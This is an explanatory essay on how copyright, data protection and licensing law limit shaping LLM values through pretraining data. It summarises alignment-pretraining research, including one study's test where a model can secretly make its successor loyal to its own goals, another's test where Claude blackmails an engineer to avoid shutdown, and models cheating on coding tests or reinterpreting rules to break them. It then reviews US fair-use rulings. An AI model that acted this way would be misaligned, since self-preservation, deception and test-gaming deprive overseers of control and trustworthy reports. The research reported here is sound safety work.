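# How copyright, privacy and data protection law limit value-shaping through pretraining data

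## What is value-shaping through pretraining data, and where does the law touch it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text, called a corpus. Along with grammar and facts, it learns tendencies to favour some conduct and judgements over others. Value-shaping through pretraining data means choosing, filtering or writing the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to influence those tendencies.

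Most of the text in a pretraining corpus has an owner, and much of it concerns living people. Copyright law limits what a developer may copy, data protection law limits what a developer may do with information about people, and contracts such as licences and website terms add further limits. Any of these can keep a text out of the corpus or make it more expensive to include, which may change the values a model learns, whether or not anybody intended it.

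### How a corpus becomes a model

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes in detail how developers collect training data. The report does not bind courts, though they may find it persuasive, according to *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Developers run crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. They also download ready-made collections, above all Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages gathered over 17 years. They buy licences from publishers, reuse what their customers have typed, and have sometimes taken whole books from pirate libraries. A developer that describes its data as "publicly available" may mean only that the text was on the internet. Scraped material of this sort made up 82% of the training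 mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

Even an unfiltered crawl contains only a selection of the web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that Common Crawl started from a list of web addresses that volunteers supplied in 2008, and that it leans towards English and towards wikis, news sites and blogs.

However the developer obtained the text, it now holds a stored copy, and engineers make more copies as they convert formats and move files between machines. Filtering software then removes duplicates, error messages, sexual content and pages that score badly on some measure of quality. It can discard as much as 90% of the raw web text. Cleaning strips menus, buttons and "read more" links from the remaining pages, and sometimes the author's name and the copyright notice too. Finally, the developer mixes several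 collections into one. The Pile, a well-known public dataset, combines 22 collections and repeats some, such as Wikipedia, so that they appear in training more often than their size alone would warrant.

In pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's weights, a large set of numbers, start out random. At each position in a text, the model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. In the Copyright Office's example from *Pride and Prejudice*, the adjustment makes "people" a little more probable after "There are few". The procedure does not separate facts from attitudes, so training on a sentence that treats a strike as a nuisance makes similar phrasing more likely, as does training on one that treats it as a right.

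The later stages use far less text. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained fairly small models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then continued with 50 billion tokens of longer and better material, a stage called midtraining. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, began with about 4 billion tokens, mostly from example conversations, and ended with 270,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. Commercial developers do not always divide the stages in the same way. Apple, for example, started with bulk web text and moved over several stages to a mixture with more high-quality and licensed text. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the statement that a company "trained on" a source about when the source was used or what it was for.

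A company that releases a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. If it publishes them, anyone can download the model and train it further. Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a single month.

### Removing, weighting and adding text

To influence a model's values during pretraining, a developer can delete text, give some text more weight, or add newly created text.

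Developers can delete pretraining data by topic, source or quality. To study how text about AI affects the behaviour of AI, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist of terms to remove such text. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other documents from the same corpus. Much deletion has no such purpose but still skews the result. Ziems and colleagues report that quality filters based on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Legal limits also work mostly by deletion, but a publisher, court or regulator decides what to remove.

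Weighting changes how often a model trains on each part of the corpus without changing its contents. A developer might train a model on encyclopaedia articles three times and forum posts once. Developers can only weight text they already have, so any rule that restricts collection also restricts weighting.

The third method is to add synthetic documents written by another model. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of them for each situation they cared about, in the form of news stories, textbook chapters, research papers and science fiction, until they made up about 1% of the training text. (They call this "upsampling", a word other developers use for repeating existing text.) The developer doesn't have to find existing text that expresses the desired view, but the model that writes the documents was itself trained on other people's text.

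### Conduct values and social outlook

The word "values" covers both conduct values and social outlook, which are easy to confuse. Conduct values concern how a model behaves as an AI system, such as whether it deceives its users, resists correction or admits to mistakes in its own work. Social outlook is the set of political, moral and cultural views that its answers tend to express, such as whether it describes a wealth tax as fair or as confiscation. Some projects fall near the border between the two, such as *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), in which researchers used synthetic documents to instil compassion for animals.

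The distinction matters because researchers study the two in different ways. They can study conduct with a controlled experiment. Tice and colleagues trained models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data, then gave each one 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one. Each question has an intended right answer, so researchers can score the models.

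Political and cultural questions seldom have a right answer to score a model against. Much of the evidence on outlook that Ziems and colleagues gather is instead about who wrote the corpus and whose writing survived the filters. An active minority of users produces most web content, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are over-represented among them. This is good reason to expect a skewed outlook, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because post-training comes between the corpus and the answers users see. A result about deception therefore may not hold for politics.

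The law probably also affects the two unequally. Text about how AI systems ought to behave covers a narrow subject, and a developer can commission more of it. Social outlook is spread across newspapers, books and discussion forums, and much of that text has copyright owners and involves identifiable people.

### Copyright, data protection and privacy

Copyright protects a work's expression, meaning its particular words and arrangement, but not its facts, ideas or opinions, so anyone may put a columnist's argument into new words. The copyright owner, who may be the author or a publisher, has the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and make adaptations such as translations. The main exception in the United States is fair use, under which a court weighs four factors to decide whether to excuse unlicensed copying. The European Union has a text and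 data mining exception, which permits copying for automated analysis. The general version of this exception lets owners opt out. In both places, copyright in most works by individual authors expires 70 years after the author's death, and the work then enters the public domain.

Data protection law depends on whom a text is about, regardless of who wrote it. The EU's main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that it is applied consistently across Europe. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that personal data has a deliberately broad meaning, covering any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use such data is the controller. It needs a lawful basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest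 that the person's own rights do not outweigh, and it may use only the data that its purpose requires. The person, whom the statute calls the data subject, has rights against the controller, including the right to learn about the processing, to see the data, to object, and in some circumstances to have the data corrected or erased. Some of these rules have constitutional rank, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights itself requires fair processing, specified purposes and a basis in consent or law, as Eurac Research notes.

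Privacy and data protection are separate rights, though both are often called "privacy law". *Data Protection as a Fundamental Right*, a chapter in a University of Groningen textbook, describes privacy as a broad protection of personal autonomy and freedom from intrusion, and data protection as the more specialised control of personal information. Someone who listens at a neighbour's door invades her privacy without recording any data. A minister's speech in parliament is public, but a file that links it to her name contains personal data. A corpus of public web pages holds far more public text linked to named people than private material, which is why data protection law reaches so much of it.

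### One opinion article on its way into a model

A newspaper in an EU country might publish a column on its website that names the health minister and accuses her of betraying rural voters by closing village hospitals. The column expresses a moral and political view, and somebody owns the copyright in its wording. It also contains personal data about both the minister and the columnist, whose byline links them to the opinions. Because those opinions are political, stricter rules on special-category data may apply.

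**Choosing the source.** The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), on which it invited comments until 30 October 2026, list news outlets among the usual targets of scraping. Our newspaper's terms of use forbid automated copying, and its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may not fetch, bars AI crawlers. In contract law, the question is whether those terms bind a company whose crawler never clicked "accept". In copyright law, it is whether the robots.txt file counts as a valid opt-out. In data protection law, it is what lawful basis the developer has for collecting claims about the minister.

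If the developer buys the newspaper's archive instead, contract law matters most. The developer needs to know whether the columnist, perhaps a freelancer, ever gave the newspaper the right to license the column for training, and whether the licence covers training or only the display of extracts. The deal also doesn't settle what legal basis the developer has for using the minister's data, because she is not a party to it.

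**Downloading and storing.** When the crawler saves the page, the developer has made a copy. The copyright questions are whether fair use or the mining exception covers that copy, and how long the developer may keep it. Data protection law also requires a controller, which could be the developer, the firm that did the scraping, or both. The answer may differ between a contractor following the developer's instructions and an archive that collected the page years earlier for its own purposes. The controller must also work out whether it has to inform the minister individually or whether a public notice is enough.

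**Filtering and cleaning.** A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia may reject an angry first-person column. Other filters keep more journalism. C4, a widely used filtered crawl, draws heavily on American news articles, along with Wikipedia and patents. If the column passes the filter, cleaning may remove its byline and copyright notice, which raises a separate question in US law of whether the developer has unlawfully removed copyright information. Data protection law raises the question of whether the developer needs the minister's name. Masking the name would leave the columnist's moral language in the training data but hide whom it was directed at.

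**Mixing.** Suppose the developer triples the weight of news, so that the column appears three times in the training data. A model is more likely to memorise repeated text. Does the exception or licence that covered the first copy also cover the others? Does this use fit the purpose for which the developer collected the minister's data?

**Pretraining and midtraining.** During training, the machines process the column in fragments and slightly adjust the model's weights. Copyright lawyers dispute whether the brief copies made along the way count, whether learning from the work is a lawful use of it, and whether the finished weights contain a copy. This last question depends on whether a substantial part of the columnist's wording survives in the weights. Data protection lawyers ask instead whether the weights contain personal data, which depends on whether someone could obtain information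 about the minister from the model by reasonably likely means, in whatever words. If the developer has another model rewrite the column as a textbook passage for midtraining, both questions arise again, because the new text may be an adaptation of the column and may still be about her.

**Post-training and release.** The developer may train the assistant to stay neutral about living politicians. This changes what users see, but the column remains stored in the model, which raises the question of whether the training does anything to satisfy an objection from the minister. Other questions are whether the developer or the user who asked is liable if the assistant repeats a paragraph of the column, and whether the minister can demand a correction if it gets the hospital closures wrong. Publishing the weights involves more parties. Each download may carry its own contract; Meta's licence for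 Llama 4, for instance, withholds permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. If the minister then asks for erasure, it is unclear which of the model's many holders has to act, and on what.

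## How far does pretraining text determine a model's values?

Removing one newspaper column from hundreds of millions of documents would almost certainly leave a model's values unchanged. Legal limits matter because they can remove whole classes of text. Whether that changes a model's values depends on how strongly such a class shapes the model in pretraining and how much of that influence remains after post-training. Researchers have tested both directly for conduct values, mostly in 2026. The evidence for social outlook is thinner, and some of it is only correlational.

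### Stories about AI and the conduct of AI

The experiment by Tice and colleagues rests on the idea that a model learns from its corpus how AI systems usually behave, then predicts and so produces that behaviour when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. A corpus with many depictions of treacherous AI systems may therefore make the assistant more treacherous.

To test this, they pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on the unfiltered web text. The second trained on the filtered text, which also left out fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The third trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents that showed AI systems choosing badly, and the fourth on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents that showed them choosing well.

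In one test question, the model has to design the training of its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developer's specification, or secretly make it loyal to its own goals. The researchers had another model write the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, they also generated synthetic documents about similar situations. For the 1,503 based on textbooks they generated none, so those questions show whether the effect carries over to new situations. Before any post-training, the models chose the bad action this often:

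| Training text | Situations the synthetic documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus negative documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus positive documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% positive text had a far larger effect than removing the 9.3% of text that mentioned AI. Tice and colleagues note that their positive documents often show an AI system considering the bad action and explain why it chose otherwise, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of AI in such a situation. The negative documents had a small effect, and none in the new situations.

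All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained with positive documents. Oddly, the model trained with negative documents also did better than the unfiltered one, possibly because post-training can more easily correct conduct that a model has already learned to recognise. The positive documents lowered average scores across seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

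A model choosing randomly between two options would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches bad conduct. The 9% is much harder to explain by chance. But even that figure measures only which of two written answers the model rates as more likely for an AI assistant, not what the model would do over a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't manage anyway. The researchers also trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive.

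The post-training was also mild. It included no reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and rewards strengthen what works. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking, so the post-training contained little that could counter the pretraining text's influence on the behavior tested.

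### What later training can undo

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a blog post from March 2026, describes a harder test of the same documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the positive documents and another copy on the same number of tokens of the negative ones. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

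On the original two-option questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the gap between the models trained on positive and negative documents mostly disappeared. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither, which may mean that the documents' subject matter had more effect than their moral. In agentic tests, such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, all three had about the same average. OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and only at the end of pretraining, so more text or an earlier start might have worked better.

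Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got a more encouraging result with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should think and behave, and on stories about AI characters who act well. In a fictional test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

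The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Anthropic's documents also differed from OpenAI's in describing a whole character and its reasons. I read both results as evidence that the effect of such text depends heavily on the training that follows.

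Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with very few examples of a model using tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model therefore relied on what its pretraining text had taught it about AI in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Later training can also fill such a gap. Training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user on an ethical dilemma brought misconduct on this group of tests close to zero.

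Model Spec Midtraining, a related method introduced by Li and colleagues in 2026, tries to control what a model learns from later examples. A developer first trains the model on documents about its model spec, a written statement of how the model should behave, and then fine-tunes it on example conversations. Such examples often fit several motives, and the documents are supposed to determine which one the model learns. Li and colleagues also compared a bare list of rules with a version that explained the values behind them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, models trained with the explanations less often reinterpreted their rules to justify breaking them.

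Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, confirmed the basic effect and then looked for its limits. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out work fairly and ignores price, or it can hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. In later cases where the two motives led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

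The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the clerk clearly put price first. This cut the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. Changing 2% of the profit-trained model's examples to favour the charter cut its preference for cheap crews from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter-trained model still recited and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

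Documents also taught rules poorly when the later examples left those rules out. In this test, every example followed the charter, but the examples required only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. The model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, against 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. This modest gain came partly from documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses, and it shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with general descriptions of the clauses. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning went on.

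Changing the method of later training also weakened the documents' effect. In one model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when later training used supervised examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheaper crew.

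The setting is artificial, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also used published methods, and the large companies may have better ones. Still, the finding about conflicting examples held across three models and a wide range of midtraining amounts. It also fits what Khursheed and colleagues found with another model and constitution. In their work, reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking overrode much of the character they had trained into the model, and often eroded a preference for America.

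### Does an earlier start make values last?

Most of these studies added their documents near the end of pretraining, which lets a developer try new documents without starting again. Tice and colleagues found that documents added in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as documents spread throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15.2% of the time with late documents and 13.2% with documents spread throughout.

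Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) take a different view of the timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents in 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. A model wrote each comment in the first person, reacting to the preceding passage as an assistant with a particular set of principles might. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training mix.

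The researchers trained several models of 3 billion parameters, some with the comments from the first token onwards, one with the comments only at the end, and others without them. All received the same post-training, on conversations written in the voice of the comments. In a test built from moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted, the model trained with comments from the start chose the risky, misaligned action 19 percentage points less often than the model given them only at the end. It also did 14 points better on the harder questions about the principles themselves. In a smaller pair of models with a fifth as much training text, these gains were only about 4 and 7 points respectively, so small experiments may understate the benefit of including the comments from the start.

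The comments also changed the models' top values. Minder and colleagues had the models choose between actions that expressed different values, such as revealing fabricated results in a drug trial or keeping quiet so that patients could still get the drug. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in models trained with the comments from the start. Learning and creativity ranked highest in all the others, including a model for which the researchers had excluded the harmful documents from learning. The excluded documents made up 5.5% of the text, a useful figure for comparison with any legal limit that works by deletion.

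These values were fairly durable. The early-start models kept their lead when the researchers varied the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60%, and after further training on chemistry, although every model got worse. But they lost most of their advantage on the dilemmas when post-training used ordinary answers instead of ones written in the same voice. Models didn't need an early start to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers have not yet tested whether the values survive reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI's effects faded.

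The experiments on conduct suggest that pretraining text sets a model's default behavior, which matters most where later training doesn't address a situation or is ambiguous about it. When later training contradicts the default, even in a small share of examples, the model often follows the later training instead.

### Moral and political outlook

*Alignment midtraining for animals* comes closest to a controlled experiment on moral outlook. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a few thousand synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good results in farming, planning and other fields. The documents contained no instruction to care about animals. The researchers then asked the model 26 questions on topics such as wildlife management and research ethics, and a second model graded its answers for compassionate reasoning.

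The document-trained model scored 77%, against 40% for one trained on pro-animal questions and answers. This comparison favours the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. A fairer comparison used a control model trained on documents generated in the same way about urban density, a topic with similar politics. The model trained on animal documents scored 56%, against 45% for the control. The animal documents also raised scores for compassion towards people, although they did not mention people.

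Most of the effect in the animal study did not last. After 5,000 unrelated training examples, the models trained on documents scored the same as those trained on questions and answers, at about 52%. Tice and colleagues found that their effects survived much more post-training. The researchers in the animal study suspect that the order matters, because they added their documents after post-training and Tice and colleagues added theirs before it. The animal study used few questions and little training, and nobody has yet checked its grading model against human experts.

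Some differences in outlook do seem to survive, and to enter post-training by another route. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the main model can learn to produce the ones people prefer. The reward model is itself usually a language model, trained further on people's choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked each one questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and looked at how it scored every possible one-word reply.

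Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom". Models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one case, the same developer trained both kinds on the same human choices, but the top answers were still "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The pretrained versions of the two models showed the same split before any assistant training.

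Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models to see how much human feedback would remove the difference. The gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It largely closed only when they used about 100,000 or more pairs of answers. Even that amount was not enough to close the gap between either family and Qwen, a Chinese model. Another team's reward models showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a training method that may preserve more of the original model.

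One-word answers are a crude measure of outlook, and Llama and Gemma differ in more than their training text, so the study can't establish which documents made one model favour freedom and the other love. It does show that post-training is not an independent check on pretraining, because the scoring may carry a slant from another developer's pretraining data. A company that builds on another developer's weights inherits the effects of that developer's data choices, including any forced by law.

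For politics, the best evidence comes from corpora that are open to inspection. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset it examined, by between 1.6 and 6.2 to one. It also compares the positions in the training data with the positions that models took. For the open model OLMo 3, the correlation (where 1 would be a perfect match) was 0.91 before post-training and 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. The model's views leaned in the same direction both times, so the lean was already there when pretraining ended.

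A correlation doesn't show that the documents caused the lean. The post-training data leaned left as well, so we can't tell what would have happened if the pretraining and post-training data had leaned in different directions. To find out, someone would have to pretrain two models on text that differed only in its politics, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers. None of the studies here did this. The experiments on conduct and compassion make a link between corpus and political outlook plausible, but its size is unknown.

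### When would a legal limit on data matter?

For conduct values, a legal limit that only removed text about AI from the corpus might do no harm. Tice and colleagues' filtered model behaved better on their questions than their unfiltered one. A limit would do harm if it prevented developers from adding text, and they need little of it. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by adding 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of pretraining, about 0.1% of the total, and Anthropic saw misconduct fall after only 14 million tokens of stories.

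A developer can use a model to write that much text. To limit this method, the law would therefore have to cover either the synthetic documents, whose legal status is a separate question, or the material they are based on. Tice and colleagues drew their situations from published articles and textbooks, but Anthropic used a constitution it wrote itself, so a developer could probably manage without protected sources. Even without this method, a developer could still use post-training, which had as much effect or more in several of these experiments.

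Removing text is more likely to change a model's social outlook, though not every removal does. Suppose a corpus holds 400,000 left-leaning documents and 100,000 right-leaning ones. If owners withdraw half of each, the ratio stays at four to one. If they withdraw half of the left-leaning documents and none of the others, it falls to two to one. A legal limit that removes less text can therefore change the corpus's political balance more.

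The effect of removing text also depends on what replaces it. Developers usually replace text they lose, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that the political make-up of separate datasets was very similar. A developer that replaces one set of web pages with another will probably end up with much the same political lean. A model's outlook is more likely to shift when the law removes most of a kind of text that has no close substitute, such as the newspapers of a small language or nearly all recent books.

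Even then, the shift has to survive post-training. Developers have good reason to correct a visible slant on a well-known controversy, and the reward-model experiments suggest that enough human feedback can narrow such a gap. They are less likely to notice and correct a missing view on inheritance, religious duty or village life that nobody thought to test for. I suspect legal limits on data have most of their effect on these untested subjects.

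## When does US copyright law let a developer train on protected works?

In the United States, a developer that trains on protected text without permission usually has to rely on fair use. Congress has written no special rule for AI training, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the courts had not settled the matter as of 5 November 2026. Two trial judges have let makers of language models train on books, for partly conflicting reasons. One appeals court has ruled against a company that trained a legal search engine on a competitor's text.

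### The four factors

A developer that claims fair use has to prove it. The Copyright Act lists four factors to consider, but no formula sets how much weight each one gets.

To assess the **purpose and character** of the use, the judge asks whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. People write novels to be read, whereas a developer copies them to train a program on how language works. But the Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original needs some further justification. A lot therefore depends on how the judge describes the purpose. If a developer trains on news articles, for example, a judge who describes the purpose as "learning patterns in language" is more likely to find the use transformative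 than one who describes it as "producing articles for the same readers".

**Nature of the work.** Creative works get more protection than factual ones. This counts against copying novels and sermons, which are also the texts most likely to express moral views, but this factor seldom decides a case.

The **amount used** normally weighs against a fair use defense because pretraining copies whole works. Judges may excuse this if the developer's purpose requires copying whole works and little of each work reaches the public.

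Copyright owners have argued that training harms the market for their works in three ways: a model can reproduce the works, the owners lose licence fees, and large volumes of machine-written text will compete with the works even when the text copies none of their wording. Lawyers call this third harm market dilution.

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office placed training uses on a scale by how likely they are to be fair use. Training a model for research, or for a closed task such as content moderation, is the most likely to qualify. Copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material, when licences are reasonably available, is unlikely to qualify. The Office rejected the argument that training needs no permission because it resembles human learning. It also accepted market dilution as a real harm, but acknowledged that no court had yet settled the point.

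### Bought books and pirated books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent digital library and trained models on selections from them. Three authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in northern California, ruled on each kind of copying separately in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

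Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said such a case would be different. They did complain that Claude would help people write competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with one digital copy and had not passed it on. Keeping the pirated library was not fair use, even though Anthropic used some of it for training, and buying a copy later did not undo the infringement.

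That left a trial over damages. The Copyright Act allows between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, and Alsup had let the case go ahead on behalf of a large class of authors and publishers. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

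The settlement required Anthropic to pay and to destroy the pirated files, but not to delete or retrain any model. It did not license future training, and it left authors free to sue over Claude's outputs. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for developers, but a settlement does not bind other courts, and this one ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning on training.

### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

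Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case differently in several respects. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative, but he thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because a child taught to write cannot produce endless competing books in seconds.

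Chhabria's dilution argument is that a model trained on books lets anyone produce large numbers of similar books at almost no cost. Some readers will buy those instead, so human authors will earn less and have less reason to write. This can happen even if the model never repeats a sentence from the books it trained on. Chhabria expected the harm to be greater for ordinary romance or spy novels than for famous authors' books, and worried that it could keep unknown novelists from being noticed. He suggested that it would make unlicensed training illegal in many circumstances.

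Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely made this argument and had offered no real evidence for it. They had argued instead that Llama could repeat their text, but experts could get it to reproduce no more than 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria rejected their claim for lost training licence fees as circular, since an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use needs permission. The ruling covers only the thirteen authors, and it left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

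The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use, whereas Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for. A developer in California therefore can't be sure that a lawful training purpose will excuse the use of pirated copies. Even if it obtains its copies lawfully, it could lose to a better-prepared market dilution claim.

### A competing product: *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

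The first appeals court to decide a case about AI training dealt with an older and simpler kind of system. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. The opinions themselves are not under copyright.

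The Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross trained its AI legal search tool. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages marked great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the questions but differed from the judicial opinions they summarized. The trial judge reviewed these headnotes and found copying beyond reasonable dispute in 2,243.

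The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, who normally sits on the Third Circuit, left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023, but he reversed course in a later *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* that this was the first US court decision on whether copying works for AI training was fair use.

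The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's system was not generative, because it only returned existing text. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

Brinsa (2026), in the commentary *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reviews the court's reasoning on each factor. Ross argued that its use was transformative because customers never saw a headnote. The court focused on the finished product instead of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build a service that did the same, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also relied on earlier cases that let programmers copy software because they needed to in order to make their own programs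 work with it. The court replied that "ease is not a justification for copying", since Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions and had used the headnotes because it was quicker.

The factual nature of the headnotes helped Ross slightly. On the amount taken, Ross said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the appeals court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them. The court was stricter on this factor than Bibas, who had decided it for Ross because the headnotes never reached the public. The market harm factor weighed against Ross because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

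The three decisions came out as follows:

| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Nature of the work | Owner | Owner | Developer, slightly |
| Amount used | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Market harm | Developer | Developer, on the evidence offered | Owner |

According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit found market harm because Ross competed with Westlaw itself. Mills overstates the decision in reporting that it ruled out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. Such a rule would be far-reaching, since these markets now exist for news and books. Thomson Reuters did argue that Ross had harmed an emerging licensing market, as the law firm Stevens & Lee explains in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, and Bibas had accepted a version of that argument.

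Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, still argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision should concern defendants in generative AI cases. The court's method could apply to those cases, because a judge who looks beyond training to the product might ask whether a chatbot that summarises the news serves the same purpose as a newspaper. Yet Thomson Reuters itself had told the court that "this is not a generative AI case", according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while the main cases against language-model developers are in New York and California.

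### The cases against OpenAI

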